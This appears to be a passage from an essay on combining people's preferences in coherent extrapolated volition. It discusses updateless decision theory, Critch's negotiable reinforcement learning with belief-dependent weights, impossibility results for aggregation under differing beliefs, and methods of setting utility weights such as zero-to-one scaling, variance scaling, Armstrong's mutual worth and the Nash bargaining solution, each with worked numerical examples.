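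One of the three says in a comment on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* that they had two kinds of revision in mind: becoming aware of new possibilities and reflecting on how to set priors. Both resemble steps in Yudkowsky's extrapolation. An open-minded Ana could therefore drop a bargain she would never have made with a better prior, but keep one that merely turned out badly for her. These two cases are hard to tell apart when the person deciding already knows she has lost.

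*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) describes a hypothetical in which Omega returns every week to ask for another $100, always citing the same coin toss. The prior still gives the toss even odds, so UDT recommends paying forever. Many people who would pay once will feel foolish by the hundredth week, when they have given up $10,000 for the sake of an outcome that never happened.

He also describes a prior with a 50% chance of living in Lizard World, where lizards reward people whose policies are updateful. The lizards play the same part as No-mega. If their reward is large enough, an updateless person with this prior refuses to pay Omega, even after learning that they live on Earth. An agent needs a broad prior to learn about unfamiliar situations, but such a prior will include many worlds like Lizard World.

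Under one remedy, which Demski calls eventual learning, an agent judges each choice by the beliefs it held some time ago, and keeps moving that point forward in time. The agent honours recent bargains but eventually stops honouring old ones. Demski doesn't insist that rationality requires this, but if extrapolated people reasoned this way, a single bargain made on behalf of humanity could expire while the aggregator was still carrying it out.

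How far back people go also determines who gains. Suppose the choice is in fact between A and B, and the aggregator maximizes the Nash product over whole policies, with a fallback of 0. The result then depends on how much the prior already includes.

| What the prior includes | Chance of A | Ana's utility | Ben's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even odds between the two cases | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| A 90% chance of the choice between A and B | 5/9 | 0.44 | 2.67 |
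| Certainty that the choice is between A and B | 1/3 | 0.67 | 2 |

Ana does better with a later prior and Ben with an earlier one. Even if both were updateless and remembered having held each prior, they would still disagree about which to use. Demski thinks we should ask which prior is correct, not just which one we hold. He argues that an AI unsure which of two priors best represents human beliefs should find out, and should not be updateless about the answer. That is reasonable if one prior is mistaken, but the first two rows may both describe sensible beliefs, held before and after Ana and Ben learned something about the coming decisions.

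A variant of counterfactual mugging in *Understanding Trust* suggests a more definite answer. Omega's coin has an unknown bias, and you see some practice tosses before Omega asks for $10. If Omega bases the $100 reward on what you would do after seeing those tosses, a UDT agent uses them to estimate the bias, and pays if the chance of the losing side is below 10/11. If the reward depends on what you would do on average over all the tosses you might have seen, a UDT agent ignores the ones you saw. So an updateless agent uses a piece of evidence when the other party's response takes that evidence into account.

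By analogy, Ana should use the 90% figure if Ben's willingness to accept C depends on what she would do after learning it. But this Ben is a prediction made by the aggregator, which could work out how he would respond to any description of Ana. The aggregator's designers would still have to choose the description. Going back to the earliest beliefs doesn't solve this either, since Demski and colleagues point out that the earliest beliefs of an agent with limited time to think can be almost anything.

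### Whether people would choose to be bound

An updateful Ana who foresaw all this might try to become someone who keeps bargains. In his 2024 post, Demski imagines a critic who says that any agent that updates has a reason to make itself updateless. He replies that he knows of no proof that updateless agents would leave themselves unmodified either.

*Understanding Trust* contains some proofs of this kind. The simplest concerns an agent that chooses its whole policy at once, in a world that responds only to its outward behaviour. Any plan that includes rewriting itself leads to the same behaviour as some plan that doesn't, so the two are equally good and the agent never gains by rewriting itself. The proof needs stronger assumptions if the agent chooses its response to each observation separately. Suppose such an agent must press a green or red button twice, without remembering the first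 press, and gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it expects to press red the other time, it presses red this time too, and would do better with a different way of choosing.

These results suggest that an updateless Ana would stay updateless, but they don't show that an updateful Ana would become updateless after it was too late to benefit. A causal Ana who doesn't yet know which choice will arise has a good reason to bind herself if Ben will do the same, but she loses that reason once she learns that the choice is between A and B. She may keep the bargain if the extrapolation lets her reconsider how she makes decisions before she learns the facts, but she may not if she learns the facts first. None of these papers discusses extrapolation, but the order of its steps could therefore decide whether people endorse the bargain.

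### When the aggregator keeps the bargain for them

An aggregator with enough power to carry out CEV could act as Binmore's philosopher-king. It could apply the agreed rule without relying on anyone to keep a promise, so people's decision theories would no longer affect the result.

The aggregator would still need authority to do this. Binmore's king has a mandate from the citizens, but an updateful Ana who knows everything wants B. If the aggregator gives her A because she would once have agreed to it, it is acting on a wish her extrapolated self no longer has. Someone must have decided that a hypothetical earlier agreement counts for more than a fully informed wish, and Yudkowsky's description of an extrapolated volition suggests the opposite.

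People alive today could give the aggregator a real mandate, because they don't yet know what it will face. Even an updateful causal agent would sign a binding contract before Omega's coin toss, and an agreement to build an aggregator with fixed weights could serve as such a contract. No one would have to be updateless or imagine being ignorant. But the contract can only cover what people don't yet know. Ana already knows she loves forests, and would bargain over the valley with that in mind.

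The contract may also need protection from the people it covers. Yudkowsky would let extrapolated people rewrite the aggregator's rule. If changing it requires unanimity, Ben's objection is enough to preserve A. If a majority can change it, the bargain is safe only while the losers are a minority. Suppose a decision would make six people worse off by 1 each and four people better off by 3 each. With equal weights, the total gain of 12 outweighs the total loss of 6, and all ten might have agreed to such decisions when they didn't know which group they would be in. But six updateful people who know they are about to lose can vote to make an exception.

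Binmore thinks that the real disagreement between utilitarians and egalitarians is about when we can trust an enforcement agency to carry out its mandate without becoming corrupt. CEV safeguards such as an off switch make this harder to settle, because the switch protects people from an aggregator that has gone wrong but also lets whoever controls it escape a bargain that has gone against them. If every losing party could use the switch, the aggregator could not enforce the bargain. As in Binmore's world without a king, it could offer only plans that nobody would want to renegotiate.

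## People who start from different beliefs

A contract with fixed weights works well for Ana and Ben only if they give similar probabilities to the decisions ahead. Suppose the aggregator will again choose either between A and B or between B and C, but both people are pessimists. Ana is 90% sure that the choice will be between A and B, where she stands to lose. Ben is 90% sure that it will be between B and C, where he stands to lose. With equal weights, the aggregator takes A in the first case and C in the second. Ana expects 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 4 = 0.4, and Ben, using his own probabilities, also expects 0.4. Each would get 1 if the aggregator always took B, so the equal-weight sum is no longer Pareto optimal in advance.

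No other fixed weights lead the aggregator to choose B every time, because Ben's weight would have to be low for B to beat A and high for B to beat C, so the weights have to depend on which case arises.

### Weights that follow predictions

In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) works out how they should change. He considers two parties, such as two nations, who might build a machine to act for both of them. They have different utility functions and different beliefs about the world. Each knows what the other believes, and neither wants to revise their own beliefs any further. They want a policy that is Pareto optimal in advance when each party judges it by their own probabilities.

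As in Armstrong's proof, an optimal policy maximizes a weighted sum of the two expected utilities. But Ana's expected utility now uses her probabilities, and Ben's uses his. Let o be something the machine might observe before it acts. The weighted sum for a whole policy adds up, over every possible o, the quantity

w_Ana × P_Ana(o) × E_Ana(o) + w_Ben × P_Ben(o) × E_Ben(o).

Here w_Ana is Ana's initial weight, P_Ana(o) is the probability she gave to o, and E_Ana(o) is the utility she would expect from the machine's next action once she had seen o. The machine can choose a different action for each observation, so it maximizes the total by maximizing this quantity separately for each o. After observing o, it therefore acts as if Ana's weight were w_Ana × P_Ana(o) and Ben's were w_Ben × P_Ben(o).

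If Ana gave the observation a probability of 0.9 and Ben gave it 0.1, equal weights become nine to one in her favour. A second observation with the same probabilities makes them 81 to one. If the two always agree about probabilities, both weights shrink by the same factor, so their ratio stays fixed, as in Harsanyi's theorem.

For the two pessimists, Ana predicted a choice between A and B, so her utility counts nine times as much as Ben's. A then scores 9 × 0 + 4 = 4 and B scores 9 × 1 + 1 = 10. Ana and Ben swap roles in the other case, so the aggregator chooses B both times.

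Critch imagines a single agent taking a series of actions without knowing whether Ana's description of the world and her utility function are correct, or Ben's are. As the agent learns which description fits, its probabilities change exactly as the weights do. Critch calls this link between facts and values a fiction, but he suggests that a person who reasoned this way might feel they were discovering answers to moral questions by observing the world.

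### A bet written into the policy

In Critch's example, Alice and Bob have a robot that will divide a cake. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice is 90% sure that the robot will see the cake as red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will see it as green. Each expects a utility of 0.9 × 30 = 27 if the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it sees red and to Bob when it sees green, compared with 20 if it always cuts the cake in half.

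A robot with fixed weights can't give both of them 27. If Alice has between one third and two thirds of the total weight, it always cuts the cake in half. Outside that range, it gives the whole cake to the person with more weight, whatever the cake's colour. At exactly one third or two thirds, these two options tie and the robot could use the colour to choose between them, but the person with less weight still can't expect more than 20.

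Neither Alice nor Bob cares about the colour of the cake. Critch and Russell's *Servant of Many Masters* (2017) compares the arrangement to a $100 bet on whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959. The year may not matter to any other decision the bettors make, but whoever settles the bet has to look it up.

In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (2018), Desai, Critch and Russell tested a simple agent of this kind in a simulated grid with two goals. One party wants the agent to reach goal 1 and believes that every move succeeds. The other wants it to reach goal 2 and believes that the ground is slippery, so a fifth of moves fail. On firm ground, the agent first headed for goal 2, but turned towards goal 1 after eight successful moves. Each success multiplied the first party's relative weight by 1/0.8 = 1.25, so eight successes raised it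 about sixfold. On slippery ground, the first slip permanently ended the first party's influence, because that party had given slips a probability of zero.

Desai and colleagues also simulated the reward that the losing party would expect, by its own beliefs, at each point. On firm ground, the party that wanted goal 2 remained hopeful until the agent turned, and then its expected reward fell sharply. They note that a party in this position may be tempted to end the cooperation.

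Whether Alice would give in to that temptation depends partly on her decision theory. The connection between these papers and updateless choice is an inference. Suppose the cake looks green and Bob is about to get all of it. An updateless Alice, like Ana in the A, B, C example, accepts her loss if Bob's willingness to lose depended enough on hers. She does so because, under her prior, the policy was worth 27 to her and equal halves were worth 20. An updateful causal Alice would rather have half of the green cake than none. Critch and Russell say that contracts with built-in bets could make negotiations more successful if the parties are still willing to uphold them after the bets are settled.

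Extrapolated people could also learn by reasoning alone that they have lost a bet. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, an online post, replaces Omega's coin with whether the millionth digit of pi is even. You have to write your decision procedure before you can calculate the digit. If you give each answer a 50% chance, you probably want a procedure that pays even when given a proof that you lost.

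Small differences in belief can eventually leave someone with almost no influence. Suppose 600 of a thousand independent events happen. The weight of someone who gave each event a 60% chance would grow by a factor of about 550 million relative to that of someone who gave each a 50% chance. Both might have accepted this in advance, because each expected their own probabilities to do better.

### Agreement for conflicting reasons

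Critch doesn't recommend that people use his rule. In an interview with Filan (2020), he calls the theorem partly a negative result and says the behaviour it describes leads to many bad outcomes. He studies Pareto optimality because a wasteful plan is more likely to leave someone worse off than they would be without a deal, and he wants nations to share powerful AI instead of fighting over it. But he warns that aiming for cooperation without regard to fairness could exploit people's different beliefs by making them bet against each other.

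The cake bet appeals to both Alice and Bob only because at least one of them is badly wrong about the chance of red. If the true chance is p, the bet is worth 30p to Alice and 30(1 − p) to Bob, a total of 30. Cutting the cake in half is worth 40 in total, so Alice and Bob can't both gain from the bet, whatever p is.

Economists call this kind of agreement spurious unanimity. Mongin and Pivato give an example of a plan under which Ana gains 20 in one state of the world and loses 10 in another, while Ben loses 10 in the first and gains 20 in the second. Each gives a probability of 0.6 to the state in which they gain, so each expects 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 10 = 8 and prefers the plan to getting 0 for certain. They disagree about which state is more likely and about which is better, and the two disagreements cancel out. Mongin and Pivato doubt that a social ranking should respect such a preference.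 The plan might still be good here, because both people would gain in expectation if they agreed on any probability between one third and two thirds.

People can also agree on a voting rule for conflicting reasons. In an example from *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025), one group supports an amendment and another opposes it, and each believes that more than two thirds of voters are on its side. Both therefore support a rule that requires a two-thirds majority. People might similarly endorse CEV if each group expects everyone else's extrapolated volition to resemble its own. Their unanimous support would then be weak evidence that the rule is fair.

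### One set of probabilities and one set of values

Harsanyi's theorem also fails when beliefs differ. The statistician Leonard Savage showed how to infer a person's utilities and probabilities from their preferences, if those preferences satisfy certain axioms. Mongin and Pivato describe a theorem, which Mongin proved in 1995, that applies when Ana, Ben and the aggregator all satisfy these axioms. If the aggregator respects unanimous preferences in advance, and Ana and Ben have different utility functions but agree about at least one pair of options, they must have identical probabilities.

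The cake example shows why. As in Harsanyi's theorem, the aggregator's valuation has to be a weighted sum of Alice's and Bob's valuations. With equal weights, the red-cake part of the sum is 0.9 × U_Alice + 0.1 × U_Bob, and the green-cake part is 0.1 × U_Alice + 0.9 × U_Bob. But an aggregator that satisfies Savage's axioms has a single utility function W and a single probability q of red, so these parts would have to equal q × W and (1 − q) × W, apart from constants. Alice's utility would then need nine times the weight of Bob's in W, and also only a ninth of it. Other positive weights have the same problem, because the ratio of Alice's weight to Bob's is always 81 times as large in the red-cake part as in the green-cake part.

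Critch's robot avoids the contradiction because it doesn't have a single W. When the cake is red, it ranks giving Alice the whole cake above halving it, and when the cake is green, it ranks halving it higher. Savage's axioms rule this out because they require the same ranking of outcomes in every state. Mongin and Pivato consider dropping that requirement, but object that preferences would then not determine a unique set of probabilities, so we couldn't say what the aggregator believed. That objection matters little if the aggregator is only carrying out a contract, but more if we want its choices to reflect one consistent view of what is good for people.

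The conflict also remains when people are less certain. Nakamura (2025), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, studies people who consider many probabilities possible but find some more plausible than others. He assumes that each person cares about some pair of outcomes between which everyone else is indifferent. If the aggregator respects unanimous preferences, it must give someone a weight of zero unless everyone shares at least one most plausible belief. Ana and Ben might consider nearly the same range of probabilities, but if her single most plausible value is 50% and his is 51%, the aggregator has to ignore one of them. Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, use a different version of the Pareto principle and find a severe impossibility even when everyone considers the same set of probabilities,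 which they too attribute to spurious unanimity.

Many economists therefore weaken the Pareto condition. Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler proposed in 2004 that the aggregator should respect unanimity only when everyone gives the same probabilities to the events that matter. The aggregator then maximizes a weighted sum of utilities, using a weighted average of people's probabilities.

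But averaging can discard what people know. In another of Mongin and Pivato's examples, Ana and Ben both start with probabilities of 49%, 2% and 49% for three states. Ana then learns that the third state is false, and Ben learns that the first is false. Each now gives the second state a probability of 4%, so their average is also 4%, although their combined evidence proves that this state is the true one. They also both give a 96% chance to the event "the first or the third state", so the restricted condition requires the aggregator to make a losing bet on that event.

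Pivato and Tchouante (2024), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, argue that finding the right probabilities is an epistemic problem and finding the right weights is an ethical one, so a single theorem needn't solve both. Their Pareto condition applies to events to which people with very different beliefs assign nearly the same probability. For example, people may disagree about the approximate size of an unknown quantity but almost agree on the probability that its hundredth decimal digit is even. The condition still leads to a weighted sum of utilities, but it doesn't determine whose probabilities the aggregator should use, so an AI could use its own.

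### Whether extrapolation removes the disagreement

Yudkowsky's extrapolated people know more than present people, and an AI that pooled everyone's evidence would avoid the mistake in the three-state example. In the discussion under *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, one participant argues that differences in belief hardly matter, because the AI could estimate probabilities more accurately than anyone else and the Pareto condition could refer to what people would want if they knew those probabilities. Another replies that this may depend on what priors are and whether people share them, but concedes that the impossibility results may be irrelevant to such an AI. A third doubts that an "accurate" probability means much outside special cases such as well-thrown dice.

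The best-known argument that disagreement should disappear is Robert Aumann's agreement theorem of 1976. Under the theorem, if two people have the same prior, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. (Something is common knowledge if both know it, both know that they both know it, and so on.) Lederman, in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, points out that the proof needs assumptions that Aumann didn't state. For example, it must be common knowledge which prior the two people share and that both update it by the standard rule.

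Critch considers a common prior extremely unrealistic, since people differ in their genes and cultures before they have met many others. *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) similarly says that people's beliefs may differ for reasons other than having different information, and that someone may keep their belief even after learning what everyone else thinks.

Shared evidence reduces such differences only when it is strong. Suppose Ana starts at 90% for some event and Ben at 10%, and both then see evidence that is four times as likely if the event will happen. Ana's probability rises to about 97% and Ben's to about 31%. If the evidence were 10,000 times as likely, both would be above 99.9%. Extrapolation should therefore settle most disagreements about well-studied facts, but perhaps not those about the distant future, where even the AI may have little evidence. People can also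 change their minds by thinking, without new evidence, and Critch admits that his framework handles this poorly. If extrapolation includes enough reflection, people might come to agree on better priors, but Aumann's theorem doesn't show that they would.

If people are updateless, the problem returns even when everyone knows all the facts. Once Alice and Bob have both seen that the cake is green, updateful versions of them no longer disagree about its colour, so they have no reason to bet on it. But an updateless Alice still judges policies by a prior that gave green a 10% chance, and an updateless Bob by one that gave it 90%, so they can still endorse the bet after seeing the result. Giving people the same information therefore does more to remove the problem if they are updateful, though none of these papers draws this conclusion.

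An aggregator could instead evaluate every policy with its own probabilities. If it thought the two pessimists' cases were equally likely, it would choose A in one case and C in the other, which it estimates is worth 2 to each person instead of 1. But updateless versions of Ana and Ben who kept their pessimistic priors would both ask it to choose B every time. The aggregator would have to refuse that shared request in order to give them the policy it expects to be better for both.

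## How the weights are set

Even if Ana and Ben agree about every probability, an aggregator that adds up their utilities still needs weights, and an equal chance of being either person doesn't determine them. Ana's utilities are 10 for the forest, 6 for the half-and-half plan and 1 for the city, and Ben's are 1, 4 and 6. If we multiply Ben's utilities by μ, someone with an equal chance of being Ana or Ben gets the highest expected utility from the forest when μ is below 4/3, from the half-and-half plan when μ is between 4/3 and 5/2, and from the city when μ is above 5/2.

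Any method of setting the weights is therefore a method of choosing μ. The table compares four such methods, using the original four plans. It assumes that if Ana and Ben don't agree, the valley stays empty, which is worth 0 to each of them.

| Method | What it sets equal between people | μ | Does it reward power? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-to-one scaling | The gap between a person's worst and best plans | 1.8 | No |
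| Variance scaling | The spread of a person's utilities across the plans | 1.78 | No |
| Mutual worth | The gain from controlling the other person's decisions | 1.67 | Yes |
| Nash solution | The gain over the fallback under the chosen plan | 1.5 | Yes, through the fallback |

All four select the half-and-half plan here, but they disagree once we add an option or change who controls the valley.

Another approach is to measure everyone's utility against a benchmark good. Each person's weight is 1 divided by the rate at which the good raises their utility. If an extra hectare of land adds 2 to Ana's utility and 1 to Ben's, each unit of Ben's utility counts twice as much as one of Ana's. Using an extra hour of leisure as the benchmark might reverse that ratio. According to *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026), Harsanyi's weights are indeterminate because many such benchmarks are valid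 units.

### From zero to one

Economists call the first method relative utilitarianism. It sets each person's worst option to 0 and their best to 1, then adds up everyone's scores. *Fair Utilitarianism* traces the scaling to a 1951 work by Kenneth Arrow, who credited Abraham Kaplan. In the valley example, the forest and the city each total 1, and the half-and-half plan totals 5/9 + 3/5 ≈ 1.16.

Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and relative utilitarianism*, derive the rule by adding an impartiality axiom to Harsanyi's axioms. Under the added axiom, society must be indifferent between two lotteries if two people have opposite and equally strong preferences between them and everyone else is indifferent. Together, the axioms give equal weights on zero-to-one scales, but someone who doubts that those scales measure strength of preference can reject the impartiality axiom.

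Suppose somebody now proposes a rubbish dump, worth −10 to Ana and 1 to Ben. Both prefer the half-and-half plan to the dump, but adding it widens the gap between Ana's worst and best options from 9 to 20, while Ben's stays at 5, so μ rises to 4. The city now scores 1.55 and the half-and-half plan 1.4, so Ana loses her half of the valley. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) notes that Arrow already saw this sensitivity to options that everyone can improve on, and avoids it by scaling over only the Pareto optimal options, which brings μ back to 1.8.

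Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, explain why it is hard to say which options should count. They want the aggregator to satisfy the expected-utility axioms, respect unanimous preferences and ignore people's names. It can't do all this and also meet two further conditions:

- Preferences about options outside the current menu don't affect how the aggregator ranks the menu.
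- Removing an option from the menu doesn't change how the aggregator ranks the rest.

Weakening the second condition leads to scaling over the menu, and weakening the first leads to scaling over everything possible. In either case, the aggregator can still ignore an option if each person considers it equal to some lottery over the others. It can ignore the badly sited road, but not the dump, because nothing else is as bad for Ana.

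Scaling over the menu can give terrible results. Peitler and Schlag take an example from another economist in which one option gives four kindergarten children 1,001 toys each but a fifth child dies, while the other gives the four 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. If these are the only options, each child gives 1 to their favourite and 0 to the other, so the extra toys win by 4 to 1. If we also count possible outcomes in which one of the other four dies, one extra toy is a tiny fraction of each of their scales, and the cure wins.

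### Two arguments for relative utilitarianism

Pivato studies the bargaining version of the rule, in which each person's scale runs from the fallback to their best acceptable outcome. If the fallback is that the valley stays empty, Ana's best acceptable outcome is worth 10 to her and Ben's is worth 6 to him, so μ = 10/6.

Pivato's first result concerns a neutral arbitrator who compares bargaining rules. One such rule, a dictatorship, gives one person all the gains and leaves everyone else at the fallback. Suppose the arbitrator considers all dictatorships equally bad, prefers a rule that is always at least as good for everyone and sometimes better for someone, and treats lotteries between rules consistently. On Pivato's scale, Ana's dictatorship gives her 1 and Ben 0, and Ben's does the reverse. An arbitrator who is indifferent between the two must also be indifferent between all lotteries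 over them, which all have a total of 1. By extending this reasoning to other totals, Pivato proves that such an arbitrator never prefers another rule to relative utilitarianism.

He thinks it is reasonable to expect this of an arbitrator but not of the bargainers. He remarks that even champions of democracy seem to feel that their own dictatorship would be a little less evil than someone else's. Extrapolation might not change that, since Ana could know everything and still think Ben's dictatorship would be worse than hers because his would leave no forests.

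The second result concerns the people described earlier, who choose one rule for an endless series of problems and expect to fill every role equally often. Pivato now allows only rules whose results don't depend on the utility scales. Among these, relative utilitarianism gives each person the highest expected utility if we can treat each problem as arising in two steps. The first step draws a problem in which everyone's gains run from 0 to 1. The second multiplies the gains in each role by a random factor, which must be independent of the problem drawn and have the same average for every role.

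Pivato calls these assumptions fairly restrictive. If people will be landlords half the time and tenants half the time, and landlords have twice as much at stake on average, the best rule gives double weight to the landlord's rescaled gains. In general, the weights can also vary with the shape of the problem.

Pivato's bargainer uses her own utility function to judge both life as a landlord and life as a tenant, so his result gives Ana no reason to care about cities. He adds that once the bargainer knows which problem she faces, she could probably do better under another rule, so the agreement requires irrevocable commitments.

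### Equal say

In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord write mainly about someone who is unsure which moral theory is right, but they think their arguments also bear on comparisons between people. They want a scale that gives every theory or person "equal say", and they argue that zero-to-one scaling doesn't do this.

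In their example, Sophie is 99% confident in a utilitarian theory and 1% confident in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. The utilitarian theory's scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, while the other theory sorts almost every act into permissible or forbidden. If both scales are set to run from zero to one, one lie is as bad under the second theory as ten billion lives of agony are under the first, so Sophie must not lie even to save her family from a murderer. A person who cared about only one yes-or-no question would have a similar advantage over someone whose best and worst outcomes were extreme and unlikely.

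The three philosophers instead divide each person's utilities by their standard deviation, so that all the sets have the same variance (the average squared distance from the mean). One of their arguments starts from someone who values every option equally and so has no influence on the choice. If we treat each person's utilities as coordinates, we can measure their say by their distance from the nearest such person. Ordinary straight-line distance is proportional to the standard deviation. But if we measure distance by the largest single difference, the same argument supports zero-to-one scaling. A second argument is based on how much a tiny increase in a person's weight would improve the outcome by that person's own standard. Only variance scaling makes this improvement equal for everyone.

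Variance also depends on how probable each option is. If all five plans for the valley, including the dump, are equally likely, μ is 3.6 and the city wins. If the dump has a probability of 1% and the other four plans are equally likely, μ is 1.95 and the half-and-half plan wins. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues take these probabilities from a fundamental prior, which doesn't change as one learns more. They acknowledge that people may have different priors, but reply that combining preferences already requires a single set of probabilities. But if the dump has a probability of 1% under Ana's prior and 20% under Ben's, somebody still has to choose between the half-and-half plan and the city.

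They also prefer one scale for all decisions to a new scale for each menu. Any of these statistical methods can produce circular choices if we apply it menu by menu. For example, zero-to-one scaling with two options is a majority vote. If one person ranks three plans A, B, C, another B, C, A and a third C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one.

Variance scaling gives no extra weight to power, and it is still open to Treutlein's objection that it can leave someone worse off than they would be with no deal. In *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, Armstrong (2018) says that his work with the same three philosophers to find a principled scale "failed" in a certain sense. He adds that a method must make someone a dictator if it is both Pareto optimal and independent of irrelevant alternatives, or if it is immune to lying.

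### The galaxy and the slug

An earlier proposal, in *Gains from trade* (Armstrong 2013), deals mainly with power. Armstrong imagines a republic that rules a galaxy meeting a slug that may own one leaf. Putting their utilities on a common scale without considering what each owns would give the slug a sizeable share of the galaxy's production. Armstrong thinks the republic would never accept this, and he doubts it would be fair, since the republic represents countless individuals.

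His solution scales each party's utilities so that its default outcome is worth 0 and the outcome it would get if it also controlled the other party's decisions is worth 1. The republic could gain only a leaf and the slug could gain a galaxy, so the scaling multiplies the republic's utilities and divides the slug's, each by a huge number. The sum then depends almost entirely on the republic's wishes.

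In the valley, Armstrong's scale matches Pivato's as long as neither person can act without the other's consent. Suppose instead that Ana owns the valley and Ben owns a spring whose water would add 1 to her utility under any plan. Controlling Ben's decisions is worth 1 to Ana, while controlling hers is worth 5 to Ben because he would turn the forest into a city. This makes μ = 1/5, and Ana gets her forest. If Ben owned the valley and Ana owned the spring, and the water would add 1 to Ben's utility, μ would be 9 and he would get his city.

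Such weights make more sense if CEV is meant as a settlement than if it is meant as altruism, because a newborn child, who has nothing that others want, would get almost no weight.

Armstrong also argues from ignorance about which side of a deal one will be on. He compares his rule with the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which would give each party the same gain h on his scale. His rule gives them x and y, and x + y is at least 2h because his rule maximizes the sum. Someone equally likely to be on either side therefore expects at least as much from his rule. They may sometimes end up below their default, which Armstrong accepts because they can expect larger gains at other times. He concedes to a commenter that people who know more about whom they will meet may prefer another rule.

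Commenters on his post found that the rule can produce strange results. Suppose Alice owns 1.1 units of a resource, Carol owns 1 unit, and both value it linearly. Alice would gain 1 from controlling Carol's share, and Carol would gain 1.1 from controlling Alice's, so Alice's utility gets the larger multiplier and she receives everything. If someone then offered to give Alice another 0.1 and Carol another 0.3, Alice would have to refuse, because Carol would then own more and receive everything. The rule also favours people who are nearly satisfied, since they have less to gain from control.

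In *normalising utility as willingness to pay*, Armstrong (2019) describes mutual worth as the amount each party would pay to go from the default to controlling every decision. He notes that variance scaling and the Nash solution don't seem to have a similar interpretation.

### Choosing the fallback

The Nash solution doesn't start with weights, but Diffractor's *Unifying Bargaining Notions (2/2)* explains how to recover them from any Pareto optimal outcome. For the half-and-half plan, the Nash weights are 1/6 for Ana and 1/4 for Ben, so μ = 1.5. Garrabrant uses the same units to make the average and the minimum agree. But any μ between 4/3 and 5/2 would also select this plan, so the outcome alone doesn't determine a unique weight.

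*A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) treats the choice of someone undecided between moral theories as a bargain among those theories. The bargaining is imaginary, so someone has to choose the fallback, which is the outcome if there is no deal. The paper's candidates include the worst available result for each party, the choice of a randomly selected party, and doing nothing. The table applies these to Ana and Ben, along with three fallbacks based on ownership.

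| Fallback | Ana's and Ben's utilities | Nash solution |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 and 0 | Half-and-half plan |
| Each person's worst plan | 1 and 1 | Half-and-half plan |
| A coin toss decides who chooses | 5.5 and 3.5 | 98% half-and-half plan, 2% forest |
| Ana has a partial claim | 5 and 0 | 46% half-and-half plan, 54% forest |
| Ana owns the valley | 10 and 1 | Forest |
| Ben owns the valley | 1 and 6 | City |

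The dump is also a problem here if the fallback is each person's worst available result. It changes the fallback to −10 for Ana and 1 for Ben, and the Nash solution becomes an 85% chance of the city and a 15% chance of the half-and-half plan. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest using each person's worst result among the Pareto optimal options, which excludes the dump. Real people may also try to make the fallback worse for one another.

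A bad fallback can outweigh even a large difference in weight. Suppose Ana's gain has an exponent of 0.99 in the product and Ben's has 0.01. Ana values the forest at 1 and the city at 0, and Ben values them the other way round. If the fallback is worth −200 to Ana and 0 to Ben, the weighted Nash solution is the city. Ana gains at least 200 from any deal, so getting the forest as well hardly changes her factor in the product. In the moral version, a theory that the agent thinks is almost certainly false could determine what the agent does.

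The result also depends on how we divide up the options. In one of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's examples, Jenny must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to spend $1 million on helping homeless people or on reducing the risk of human extinction. She gives two moral theories equal credence. On the first, how she spends the money matters most, and reducing extinction risk is better, while on the second, it matters most that she doesn't kill. If she bargains over each decision separately, with each theory's worst result as the fallback, she tosses a coin both times, and the expected value is 0 on each theory. If she bargains over both together, she reduces extinction risk and doesn't kill, which has a value of 9 on each theory.

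This dependence is a problem because nobody can consider all their decisions together, and any smaller grouping seems arbitrary. A weighted sum with fixed scales avoids this problem when the issues are separable. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also dislike that the Nash solution ranks splitting a charitable budget equally with tossing a coin to decide where all of it goes. They tentatively conclude that at least one version of the weighted sum is better than bargaining.

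### What choosing in advance settles

Judging whole policies in advance favours setting the scale once rather than anew for each menu, and it favours bargaining over Jenny's two decisions together. This approach also fits how Cotton-Barratt and colleagues measure variance. They avoid basing the measure on a person's current beliefs because the scale would then change as the person learned more, and people might choose options they knew they would later regret. They don't mention updateless choice, so this connection is an inference.

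But people can apply zero-to-one scaling, variance scaling or the Nash solution to the same policies under the same prior. Being updateless gives them no reason to choose one over another. It also doesn't determine which possible options count, as the different probabilities for the dump show.

Armstrong (2017), in *A permutation argument for comparing utility functions*, tries to derive a comparison from ignorance alone. In a comment, Cotton-Barratt suspects that Armstrong is getting "something for nothing". He thinks the way the argument matches things up hides an assumption, and that another matching would produce a different comparison.

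A different kind of ignorance, about one's own utility function, does suggest a scale, though a questionable one. According to *intertheoretic utility comparison examples*, the gap between a person's best and average outcomes is how much utility they would give up to learn their utility function if they knew nothing about it. Setting this gap equal for everyone would give more weight to people who find most options nearly ideal and a few terrible. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reject this scale because it gives less weight to people with the reverse pattern, and they see no reason to treat the two differently.

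Whether power affects the outcome depends on what the prior already includes. Armstrong assumes that a default exists and speculates that some extension of updateless decision theory might derive the right one from first principles. Suppose Ana and Ben use the Nash solution before they know who will own the valley, and that without a deal the owner will do as they like. If each is equally likely to be the owner, the fallback is 5.5 for Ana and 3.5 for Ben, and the Nash solution selects the half-and-half plan with near certainty. If both think Ana has a 90% chance of being the owner, the fallback is 9.1 for her and 1.5 for him, and the Nash solution gives the forest an 80% chance. Ana is updateless in both cases, but in the second she keeps most of the advantage she expects from ownership.

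## Threats, copies and altered values

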